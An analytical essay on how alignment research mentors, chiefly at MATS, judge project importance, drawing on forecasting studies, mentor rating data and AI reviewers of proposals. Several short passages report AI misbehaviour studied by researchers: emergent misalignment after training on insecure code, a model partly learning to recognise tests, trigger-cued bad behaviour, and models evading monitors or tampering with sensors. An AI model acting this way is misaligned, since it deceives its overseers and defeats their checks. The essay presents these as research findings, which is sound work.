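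The experts didn't agree with each other much either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each person's answer counts toward the majority, so people tossing coins in groups of five would match it 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematical complexity often misled people into picking the more complex idea when it had lost. A mentor who is easily impressed by mathematics could make the same mistake with a proposal.

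With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. Wen's team describes the pairs as a challenging subset. The experts had written between two and 90 papers each, so not all of them were senior. A mentor would also normally spend more than nine minutes on a project they were about to supervise.

The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a tool that searches for papers. It got 77% right on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, while GPT-4.1 without that training did about as well as chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy from a much smaller model trained in a similar way. These models learned from thousands of past results, but no alignment mentor has seen thousands of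 past projects along with a verdict on whether each one reduced a risk.

The experiment also tests how well people predict results, whereas a mentor has to judge whether a project matters. Someone could correctly predict that one defence against prompt injection will beat another on three benchmarks, even though neither would stop a real attacker. A mentor might be very bad at predicting which defence will score higher but quickly notice that no developer would use either. The poor scores are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of experimental results, but they don't show how well anyone judges importance.

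*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most careful recent test of research taste, doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. It gave 24 researchers with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind eight problems in AI development, each with a score to improve. The researchers chose experiments, and an AI agent carried them out. Every attempt had the same limited computing time, so a high final score depended largely on choosing experiments well. The best AI model matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time.

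### Whether seniority helps

If experience improves judgement, senior experts should predict better than junior ones. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested this in economics by asking academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 conditions, some with payment for each unit of work and some with psychological incentives.

Academics with higher rank or more citations were no more accurate than their colleagues. Working in a relevant field or having experience of the setting made no difference either. As a group, the experts made forecasts that were closer to the results than the non-experts' forecasts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 conditions. Ranking usually matters most to a mentor, who has more proposals than places and needs to know which are best.

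The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps when each person knows something and they make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. It couldn't make the experts in Wen's study accurate, because they seem to have known very little about which idea would win. A programme that collects three opinions on a proposal therefore can't assume their average is reliable until it has checked that the individual opinions are better than chance.

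DellaVigna and Pope later ran a follow-up with a simple button-pushing task, changing the details to see whether the results would hold. The results mostly held, but experts' forecasts were unreliable, according to Chicago Booth's *why experts are often bad predicting test results*. Pope concluded that people are worse at forecasting results than they think.

These studies make it unsafe to assume that the most prominent person is the best judge, although judging how workers respond to incentives differs greatly from judging alignment research, and a professor's rank is only roughly comparable to a mentor's seniority. DellaVigna and Pope found that effort, confidence and ability shown on earlier forecasts predicted accuracy to some extent, so a programme would do better to look at how accurate a mentor's past predictions were.

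A mentor's confidence can be especially informative. *SciPredict* (2026) asked scientists to predict the results of experiments in their own specialities across the natural sciences. They were right only about 20% of the time, but they had a good sense of which questions they could answer. They were right on 80% of the questions they had rated as feasible to predict and 5% of those they had rated as infeasible. A mentor who says "I really can't tell" about one proposal and "I'm sure nobody would use this" about another may be giving useful information both times, which a plain yes or no would leave out.

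### A result that surprised safety researchers

In early 2025, alignment researchers had a chance to predict an important result in their own field. Owain Evans and his colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. Unexpectedly, the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did this about 20% of the time on neutral, open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

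Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The respondents didn't know which results the team had found, Evans explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, where he calls the exercise "a little survey". They rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the model's admiration for Hitler and its hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The survey was pre-registered, meaning the team committed to its plan before collecting answers, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

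Ratings of surprise don't measure importance, since someone can think a result is unlikely and still want to spend a day checking. But mentors do turn down experiments that they expect to show nothing. If a fellow had proposed training a model on bad code to see whether it would start praising dictators, a sensible mentor could easily have suggested something more promising. Evans's team found the effect by chance. Perez's habit of trying quick experiments before ranking problems by importance is a reasonable defence against wrongly rejecting such projects, at least when an experiment needs few resources.

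After the result came out, one forum commenter said it was the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, because they had always expected training to have effects nobody could foresee. That may be true, but nobody can check it because the commenter hadn't written the prediction down. A general expectation of surprises also wouldn't have led anyone to try insecure code.

Researchers have since tried to make such results more predictable. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on various datasets, 32 in all, and measured whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour became more common. They then asked AI forecasters to predict the outcomes from the training data. The best general-purpose models did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system reached 0.80. It combined an AI model's reading of the data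 with figures such as how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs.

Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted no increase would have been right about 78% of the time. The team used measures that don't reward this strategy, and a programme testing its mentors would need to do the same.

### What mentors' ratings of fellows measure

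MATS has years of recorded judgements by mentors, but they are about fellows rather than projects. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", roughly how far the fellow shares the programme's purpose. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines these scores for four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each.

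The single factor mentioned earlier explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, depending on the cohort, and each score contributed to it about equally. If the scores had been unrelated, the largest factor would have explained little more than a quarter. The observed shares are what you would expect if each pair of scores had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6.

MATS puts this down to the halo effect. But people who are good at research may also tend to know more about AI safety. The scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but a separate test of safety knowledge could. Someone who took part in two MATS cohorts has suggested asking applicants basic alignment questions, such as why a system trained by reward might start to seek power, without letting them use the internet or an AI model. If MATS gave fellows such a test and the results hardly matched mentors' scores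 for safety knowledge, the halo explanation would look much stronger.

Whatever the cause, a mentor who gives high marks for execution will usually give high marks for safety knowledge too, so these scores are a poor way to find the fellow who runs excellent experiments without knowing what they are for. None of the four scores measures whether the fellow's project matters, and a mentor who proposed the project would be poorly placed to judge that.

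MATS also tried to predict the ratings from fellows' application data. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that this data explained 8% of the variation in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. Each analysis used several measures and covered only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is probably luck. MATS concludes that it can hope to spot applicants who are likely to struggle, but that ranking the best ones precisely is largely guesswork. The ratings may also depend on things that no application could show, such as how well the fellow and mentor get on.

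### Whether good researchers know what matters most

Habryka and Kidd, who had argued over MATS's acceptance rates, also disagreed about the ratings. Kidd had cited the ratings, job placements and coding test scores as evidence that fellows' technical ability was rising. Habryka's best guess was that more mentors now wanted basically just machine learning skill and that MATS had become good at supplying it.

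Habryka wanted to know how each mentor's ratings had changed over time, but Kidd had no graphs of the ratings ready. That would be worth finding out, because the average also depends on who the mentors are. If mentors who care mostly about coding replace those who care mostly about strategy, the average can rise even though no individual mentor thinks their fellows have improved. It can also stay flat while the fellows change a great deal.

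Kidd replied that Habryka was basically right about what mentors wanted. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to choose fellows mainly for research ability, and to think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. He also suggested that mentors may come to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments.

Habryka agreed that people can often learn taste on the job, though he was very pessimistic about recruiting anyone who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk. But he didn't think being a good researcher makes someone a good judge of strategy. He wrote that most of the MATS mentors whose research he thinks is good "don't necessarily themselves know what's most important for the field".

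If he is right, the plan to learn strategy on the job has a serious weakness, because a fellow can't learn it from a mentor who doesn't understand it. The fellow would learn to run good experiments and pick up the mentor's opinion of what matters, but couldn't tell that the opinion was less reliable than the technical advice. Neither of them offered evidence about how mentors' past judgements had turned out. Habryka was comparing mentors' priorities with his own, and many mentors would say his are wrong.

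### Why jobs, papers and citations don't settle it

MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It has more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations in total, and reports an h-index of 59, which means that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. These are good results for a young programme.

But the mentor in the invented example could produce similar figures. If all 38 fellows wrote competent papers and three-quarters of them found jobs in the field, the programme would report the same figures whether none, 14 or all 38 of the projects mattered.

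Jobs, citations and publication counts all measure something other than whether a project mattered. A job shows that an employer wanted the person, perhaps for skills they could have shown equally well on a pointless project. Citations show that other researchers are interested in the subject. The number of publications depends partly on how long people have had to write them. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, ten of the 12 respondents from one 2024 group reported publishing something after the programme, compared with six of the 18 from the most recent group, who had had less time.

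The figures can't show how much difference MATS made, either. It accepts a small share of its applicants, and many of the people it accepts would have published papers and found jobs anyway. MATS could estimate its own effect by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. That comparison would be worth making, but it wouldn't show whether any project reduced a risk.

### A test of mentors' judgement

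A programme could measure mentors' judgement by recording what they expect of each project and checking later. Each mentor would fill in a short record for every proposal they seriously considered, including those they rejected, and nobody could change it afterwards. For the monitor project described earlier, it might read:

> I think there is a 75% chance that the experiment gives a clear answer, and a 20% chance that within two years someone outside the project uses the result to change how they train, test, monitor or release an AI system. The most likely user is the team that runs the monitor. The step I trust least is the assumption that later models will evade monitors in the same ways as today's. I approve the project.

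The mentor gives separate percentages for the experiment and its importance, because they may be confident that it will work but doubt that it matters. They also name a likely user, so that there is somebody to contact in two years' time.

Other people would then rate the same proposal without seeing the mentor's record or the authors' names. They would include one senior researcher who shares the mentor's agenda and one who doesn't, because people who share an agenda may make the same mistakes. The programme should also ask someone with only a year or two of experience. If junior raters predict as well as senior ones, mentors can spend their time on something else. An AI model could add a rating at almost no cost.

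Senior judgement is hardest to test on rejected proposals, because a programme normally never learns how they would have turned out. It can therefore count its false acceptances but not its false rejections. It could easily follow applicants who carry on elsewhere, but they are probably more determined than the rest or have better ideas. A fairer method is to give places to a random sample of rejected proposals. A different mentor who doesn't know about the rejections should supervise them, because a supervisor who expects a project to fail can help to make it fail.

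After two years, a panel would review each project without knowing who had approved it or what anyone had predicted. It would ask whether anyone had used the result, beyond citing it, and what they had done differently. A developer might have changed how it trains a model, or another team might have dropped a line of research after reading a negative result. Company staff may need to answer in confidence, since much of what they do with research is never public. If an experiment failed, the panel would also ask whether anyone had been ready to use a successful result, so that bad luck doesn't count as bad judgement about importance.

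The programme could score the percentages with a Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between each prediction and what happened (1 if somebody used the result, 0 if nobody did). Lower is better. If one proposal in five matters, somebody who says 20% every time scores 0.16. The mentor in the invented example, saying 37% for each approved proposal and 10% for each rejected one, would score about 0.14. Despite this small difference in score, a programme with 38 places would include nearly twice as many useful projects if it followed the mentor's judgement than if it chose at random. The programme should therefore report the two kinds of error as well as the score.

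Detecting a small difference also takes many projects. If mentors are right 70% of the time, the programme would need to follow about 40 approved and 40 rejected projects to have a roughly 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. If they are right only 60% of the time, it would need about 150 of each. If MATS's three yearly cohorts were all as large as the summer 2026 one, and a tenth of places went to rejected proposals, it would have about 36 rejected projects to follow after a year. This might be enough to judge mentors as a group, but individual mentors supervise too few fellows for anyone to rank them this way.

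The drawback of setting aside those places is that most would probably go to rejected projects that turn out not to matter. In the example, only about four of 40 would matter. But if the rejected projects turned out to matter as often as the approved ones, MATS would have learned that this part of its selection doesn't help it pick projects that matter.

Two years is too short for some research. A mathematical theory of agency might have no users for a decade, and a panel that marked it as a failure would push mentors towards projects that find users quickly. The panel should be able to answer "too early to say" and look again after five years. The use of a result is also an imperfect sign that it reduced a risk. A developer could adopt a training method that lowers the rate of bad behaviour in tests, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later find that the model had partly learned to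 recognise the tests. The panel would have to judge separately whether the result made the original threat less likely, and its members may disagree.

Programmes can start with the parts that take the least effort. MATS already asks fellows for a written plan halfway through, and people other than the mentor have graded those plans. Each grader could also estimate the percentage chance that somebody will use the result. Mentors could predict the outcome of a fellow's next experiment before it runs. Within weeks, they would have a record to learn from, though only of how well they predict experiments.

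## Dividing scarce senior time among many projects

A mentor can judge only the projects they have time to read. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations needed. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation with money for new staff may still be unable to take them on.

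Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision. To judge candidates, the interviewees relied most on having worked with them, or on a reference from a researcher they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation at the end of a programme, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers might learn less from this than they hope, since the four scores that MATS mentors already give each fellow behave much like a single overall impression.

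Teichman describes the study as a non-quantitative synthesis of impressions. MATS chose the organisations, and it has an interest in finding that the field needs more mentoring because it runs a mentoring programme and asked for donations in the same report. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring by people in the field, also finds that there are too few senior researchers. But it relies heavily on Teichman's interviews for this finding, so it adds only a little independent support.

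### Why MATS turns mentors away

MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026, which seems odd if senior supervisors are so scarce. The previous summer, 115 people applied and 57 mentors took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. But a shortage of mentors could mean too few willing people, too few who are good enough, too few hours from each, or too little money to pay for fellows. MATS and the organisations in Teichman's study mostly face different shortages.

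MATS has plenty of willing mentors, but it asks each of them for perhaps two hours a week over ten weeks. An employer needs someone to supervise a new colleague for years. A researcher can easily have time to mentor for MATS but not to supervise a new hire.

Quality is harder to assess. MATS has set its rating threshold partly to fit the number of places, so some of the people it rejects may be good mentors.

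The number of places depends on money. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. At those rates, 120 fellows would cost about $5.2 million before housing, food, travel and staff. In winter 2024–25, mentor applicants wanted nearly three times as many fellows as MATS expected to accept, so it would have filled its places well before using all the mentorship on offer.

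MATS has also added mentors faster than fellows. In summer 2022, it had seven mentors for 31 fellows, or more than four fellows per mentor. For summer 2026, it announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows, though some mentors share projects.

MATS is probably limited most by a combination of money and hours from the mentors its advisors rate most highly. More people offering to mentor would help little. More money would pay for fellows to work with mentors MATS now turns away, but nobody has measured how much worse those mentors' judgement is.

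Other programmes and employers have different limits. Some large organisations in Teichman's study had supervisors with time to spare but couldn't get approval for new posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Those fellowships presumably have enough mentors and money, but too few applicants who meet their standard.

### The hours in one cohort

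MATS's *Summer 2026* promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor for ten to twelve weeks. If 120 fellows each get an hour and a half a week for ten weeks, they use 1,800 hours of mentors' time. That is about a year of full-time work for one person, or 18 hours for each of the 100 mentors. The total would be 1,200 hours at the promised minimum, and 2,400 at the two hours a week the typical fellow reported in winter 2023–24. These figures leave out the time mentors spend choosing fellows, reading drafts and answering messages.

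About 2,200 people applied for that cohort. Most of them didn't have to submit a research proposal, but we can ask how much of senior researchers' time it would take to review one from every applicant.

| Use of senior time | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring the whole cohort | 120 fellows × 1.5 hours × 10 weeks | 1,800 |
| An hour on every applicant's proposal | 2,200 × 1 hour | 2,200 |
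| Ten minutes on every applicant's proposal | 2,200 × 10 minutes | 367 |
| An hour on each finalist's proposal | 600 × 1 hour | 600 |
| An hour on each accepted fellow's project | 120 × 1 hour | 120 |

Giving every applicant an hour would take more senior time than mentoring the people who got in. Ten minutes each is feasible, but the results might be close to useless. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal individually, and their scores agreed no better than chance. Discussion improved agreement but took another four minutes per proposal, and having two people discuss every application would double the senior time required.

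Spending an hour reviewing each project just before it starts is a much better use of senior time. Each fellow uses about 15 hours of a mentor's time over the ten weeks, so the reviews would add only a fifteenth to the mentoring time. The reviewer could be someone outside the stream who hasn't already agreed to the project. If the reviews led eight of the 120 fellows to swap a pointless project for a useful one, they would redirect as many mentor hours as they took. They would also save each of those fellows about 400 hours of their own work.

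Even across the whole field, reviews would take a modest amount of time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Spending an hour on a review for each would take 2,000 to 2,500 hours, not much more than the mentoring time in one large MATS cohort. The difficulty is finding enough reviewers whose opinions are worth having, since the obvious candidates are already mentoring.

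### Ways to stretch a mentor's time

Most methods of saving senior time hand technical help to someone else. This is sensible, because a fellow with a broken training script needs hours of help from someone competent, who doesn't have to be the field's best judge of research. Deciding whether the project matters takes less time but is harder to delegate.

Research managers already take over some of the planning and unblocking at MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds them particularly hard to recruit, although it argues that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher. If so, a programme shouldn't rely on managers to decide which threat models are plausible, but they can still make sure that somebody does. For example, a manager could schedule a review of the path to impact for week two and make sure that a discussion of the latest results doesn't replace it.

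Former fellows can help with more of the research itself. Arthur Conmy, who came through Nanda's MATS stream, now runs his own and meets his fellows in groups for an hour a week. He tells MATS applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch, so fellows who can already do the work get his judgement about what to do next. But a recent graduate of a stream has usually learned what matters from the mentor they would be helping, so their agreement with that mentor is weak evidence that a project is worthwhile.

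A co-mentor from elsewhere may be more independent, depending on how they joined. In the large stream that starts with a pitch session, some projects get co-mentors who asked to join, probably because they liked the idea. They can give the fellow a lot of technical help, but a programme that wants a second opinion on the project's importance should ask someone who didn't volunteer.

Group supervision saves time when fellows have similar problems. If a mentor with four fellows replaces weekly 90-minute individual meetings with a two-hour group meeting and half an hour alone with each fellow, the weekly total falls from six hours to four. The other fellows can answer many technical questions, and someone new to a project may ask what it is for. But fellows may be less willing to admit doubts in front of colleagues, and may go along with whatever the mentor says first. The mentor could ask everyone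 to write down their main objection to a project before anyone speaks.

An agent foundations stream in the same cohort adds group meetings to individual ones rather than replacing them. Each fellow gets an hour alone with the mentor every week, and the two-hour group meeting may include outside collaborators. This doesn't save the mentor any time, but the fellows can hear from people with no stake in their projects.

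### Short trials before full mentoring

Programmes can also save senior time by mentoring fewer people for the full term. Suppose a mentor spends one hour on each of 32 people during a short trial, then an hour and a half a week for ten weeks on each of the best eight. This takes 152 hours, compared with 480 for giving all 32 the full ten weeks.

Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials for hiring, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others said even three-month fellowships were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. This would presumably be even harder to judge in four weeks.

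There is a good case for watching people work, though, because a trial at least resembles the job. MATS reports that in three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted whom it would admit but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted.

The trial tells a mentor more about applicants' sense of what matters if they choose the problem themselves, as they do in Nanda's stream. If the mentor sets the problem, the trial mainly tests how well they carry it out. But people with four weeks to impress someone will tend to choose a problem that gives a result in four weeks. A mentor who lets the trial project grow into a full one is then supervising a topic chosen to fit the deadline, so successful candidates should have to make the case for their project again before they continue.

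### Less senior mentors

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time, remote programme that accepts less senior mentors so that it can run more projects. SPAR says it typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and that mentors commit two to ten hours a week. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects over three months, which SPAR described as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship yet. If each project had its own mentor, working the minimum two hours a week, they would provide about 3,400 hours in total, nearly twice the estimate for the MATS cohort.

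The people who join get technical guidance from someone who has recently done similar work, which may be as useful as help from a senior researcher who hasn't written code for years. The mentor's judgement of a project's relevance is less reliable. Mentors join partly to get help with their own projects, and SPAR tells them that mentoring will expand their capacity and give them experience managing research. A mentor with a few years' experience may therefore be the only person who has asked whether the project matters, and they have an incentive to conclude that it does.

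It is unclear how much projects lose when they get less senior time. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, academics of higher rank were not better forecasters, and nobody has shown that senior alignment researchers judge importance better than someone a few years into the field. SPAR could test this fairly easily by asking a senior researcher to spend an hour on each of the 130 projects before it starts, and having another junior mentor do the same without seeing the first review. If both kinds of reviewer raised the same serious objections, SPAR could drop the senior review.

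### AI models as first reviewers

A programme could also have an AI model read every proposal first. This would take almost no senior time, and models are already quite good at some of the work.

Language models can often predict which experiments will improve a score. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' predictions with actual results in 269 cases. Each model received a machine learning program's code, its current score and a description of a proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, a team that ran only the idea Claude ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the benefit of running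 the best one.

A fellow with ten possible experiments and time for two could use this sort of help before asking a mentor, but accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on identifying abusive comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a small model with a similar weakness. Its accuracy fell from 77% in language processing to 46% in other fields, where guessing would score about 25%. A model that forecasts well in one area of alignment may therefore do much worse in a new one.

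Models can also suggest experiments that a project is missing. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a mid-2026 test, took four alignment papers and removed everything except the main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments at a time, and another model checked whether these matched the ones the researchers had run. Together, the seven models found all eight of the hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another.

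The difficult paper was about models that seem well behaved until a prompt contains a cue related to their bad training data. The researchers then tested inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it at other times. None of the tested models suggested this experiment, even though it bears directly on whether a safety method works. They did propose other sensible experiments, such as asking a tester to find the hidden cue without seeing the training data, so a failure to match the paper doesn't mean the ideas were bad. A commenter who was building a similar test worried about the small number of papers and found an error in the check for whether models had seen them before.

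A mentor could use such a model to find missing controls in a fellow's plan. But all of this concerns whether an experiment will work or support its conclusion. The same help could make the typo benchmark paper very thorough without showing whether the benchmark matters for alignment.

Baig and colleagues came closer to testing judgements of relevance, and found that even the best model fell well short of experienced researchers. Presentation also easily swayed the models. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

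The team also asked five models which proposal in each pair would matter more for making advanced AI safe, and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated fairly strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' preferences barely correlated with those importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23), but correlated moderately with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The models may have been bad at recognising importance. Alternatively, the researchers, who read each proposal for a few minutes, may have been drawn to fresh ideas. If so, a model could score higher on this test by learning to prefer novelty, and become a worse judge of what matters.

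These scores date from August 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But they chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so models' judgement about importance may not be improving as fast.

For now, it would be a mistake to let a model reject proposals by itself. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals matter, and a model correctly judges 60% of those that matter and 60% of those that don't. The best model in Baig's study scored 60%, but that was for choosing between pairs, so this is only an illustration. The model would pass 44 proposals, 12 of which matter. The mentor would have less than half as much to read, but eight of the 20 proposals that matter would be rejected before any person saw them.

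A model can do more good by improving the proposal before a senior researcher reads it. Baig's team classified 129 disagreements between its researchers. Of these, 17% arose mainly because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier work. A model could catch many of these problems by summarising the plan for its authors to correct and searching for similar studies. The senior researcher's hour should go to disagreements that come from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave (23% of the total) or from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count (21%).

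For the monitor project, the model might find a similar published test and point out that the rewritten records need checking by hand. But it couldn't find out what the monitoring team would do with a borderline score unless someone at the company had written that down where the model could read it.

### More projects to judge

The models that save reviewers time also produce more proposals for them to review. In December 2025, Baig and his colleagues used a model to write 40 proposals on AI control. They entered the best two, without saying who had written them, in the first round of selection for projects to pitch to Anthropic's January 2026 fellows. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, competing with proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI. Nobody noticed that a model had written either one.

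A person using an AI model can produce professional-looking proposals much faster than anyone can judge them. A senior researcher would take 20 hours to review 40 such proposals at half an hour each. That is more than the 15 hours a MATS fellow gets from a mentor over ten weeks, at an hour and a half a week.

AI agents can now carry out many of the projects too. In Anthropic's experiments on measurable alignment failures, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers on the chosen benchmarks. In another Anthropic study, nine agents worked in parallel from different starting directions. Its researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Someone has to decide whether improving on such an evaluation would make any future system safer,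 and agents can then spend thousands of hours acting on that decision.

Reviewing more projects could use up the time that AI saves. If a fellow can finish three projects in ten weeks, the mentor's 15 hours allow only five per project. Giving each project an hour of outside review would take 360 hours for a cohort of 120 fellows, compared with 120 hours if each fellow had one project. Mentors may regain some of that time if models take over debugging. But Teichman's interviewees said that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI code that senior ones would catch, so fellows may still need a good deal of technical supervision.

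Programmes can at least keep the number of serious projects from outgrowing the time available to judge them. Fellows could run as many one-day trials as they like without asking anyone, but before any project takes more than a week, they could explain to a mentor which people would use the result.

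## When mentors share the same tastes

Even mentors with plenty of time may all reject the same good idea. Alignment is a small field in which many researchers have trained one another, so its mentors may share more errors than you would expect from so many people.

### How a taste spreads

Mentors pick fellows who suit their agendas. According to MATS, interpretability streams in summer 2026 favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Much of this is ordinary hiring for the skills the work requires, but an applicant with an unusual idea still has to find a mentor whose agenda it fits.

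Applicants' opinions may matter too. MATS asked them to rank risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth made at least one stream's list, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Someone with a low score may know little about AI risk, or may have thought hard about it and reached a different conclusion.

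Some fellows then become mentors. Joshua Engels, a former fellow who worked with Nanda, has his own stream for winter 2027, listed alongside Nanda's in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*. Alex Cloud, one of the two fellows behind "Subliminal Learning", has also been a MATS fellow and became co-mentor of the stream run by Turner, an alignment researcher. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS, founded Apollo Research, became a mentor and joined the advisors who rate mentor applicants. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme.

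People already in the field also write references. In summer 2026, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made at least one stream's list, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such referees have often done relevant work already, so the reference can't explain the whole gap.

Funders may then see many capable people working on an agenda and conclude that the field has independently judged it promising. This step is the least documented, but funders and mentors do overlap. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is listed as a MATS mentor. On Manifund, a site where individuals fund projects, Nanda backed a grant for sparse autoencoder research that involved one of his former fellows, who was then in the MATS extension. He disclosed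 the connection, and a funder who knows a subject well will often have trained some of the applicants. But the support of the mentor, the fellow and the funder reflected largely the same opinion, so it did not amount to three independent endorsements.

Mentors can come to share the same tastes without anyone behaving badly. Suppose half of all mentors work on an agenda that produces papers quickly and half on a slower one, and that fellows from the quick agenda are twice as likely to become mentors. If each generation of mentors replaces the last, the quick agenda's share rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, then to 89%. By then it would look like a consensus, even though nobody had compared how likely each agenda was to reduce a risk.

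Newer agendas can spread the same way. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one former participant reports founding the research organisation Timaeus around a particular agenda, and thought something similar would probably have appeared anyway, but later. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Wentworth, who dismisses most current alignment work, has said that researchers using this theory are heading in a useful direction.

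### What shared errors cost

Suppose any one mentor would reject a worthwhile but unusual project 60% of the time. Its author can approach three mentors and needs only one to accept. If the mentors judge independently, all three reject it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they have identical tastes, the other two give the same answer as the first, so all three reject it 60% of the time.

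Real mentors probably fall somewhere between independent judgment and identical tastes. If three mentors all give the same answer half the time and judge independently the other half, all three reject the project about 41% of the time. Adding more mentors helps far less when they share the same tastes. Ten independent mentors would all reject the project less than 1% of the time, while ten with identical tastes would do so 60% of the time.

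Independent mentors also let more bad projects through. If each of three mentors would approve a pointless project 30% of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 66% if they judge independently, but only 30% if they always agree. A programme with varied mentors therefore has a greater need for outside review before work starts.

Approving some pointless projects is probably worthwhile, because each wastes only a few months of one fellow's time, while an idea that every mentor rejects may never be tested. But this depends on how many unusual projects are good, which nobody knows.

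### Do easy problems win?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that the field selects for work on easy problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice studies eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a question.

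After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets modest results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, even though it is hard to tell whether his work improves humanity's chances of survival. When this happens across the field, most researchers end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the right ones. Wentworth compares them to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

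He adds that people turn away from hard problems before anyone selects against them. His third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. The people around her treat the easier work as useful, so she never has to ask whether it is. A mentor who has also made no progress on the harder question would struggle to show her where to begin.

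Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agreed that most such work fits Wentworth's description, but thought that dismissing all of it held the field to an impossible standard. In his view, early progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on that problem. He drew a comparison with research on making AI more capable, where specialists in language and vision once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that didn't address the real problem of intelligence. Gao also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast.

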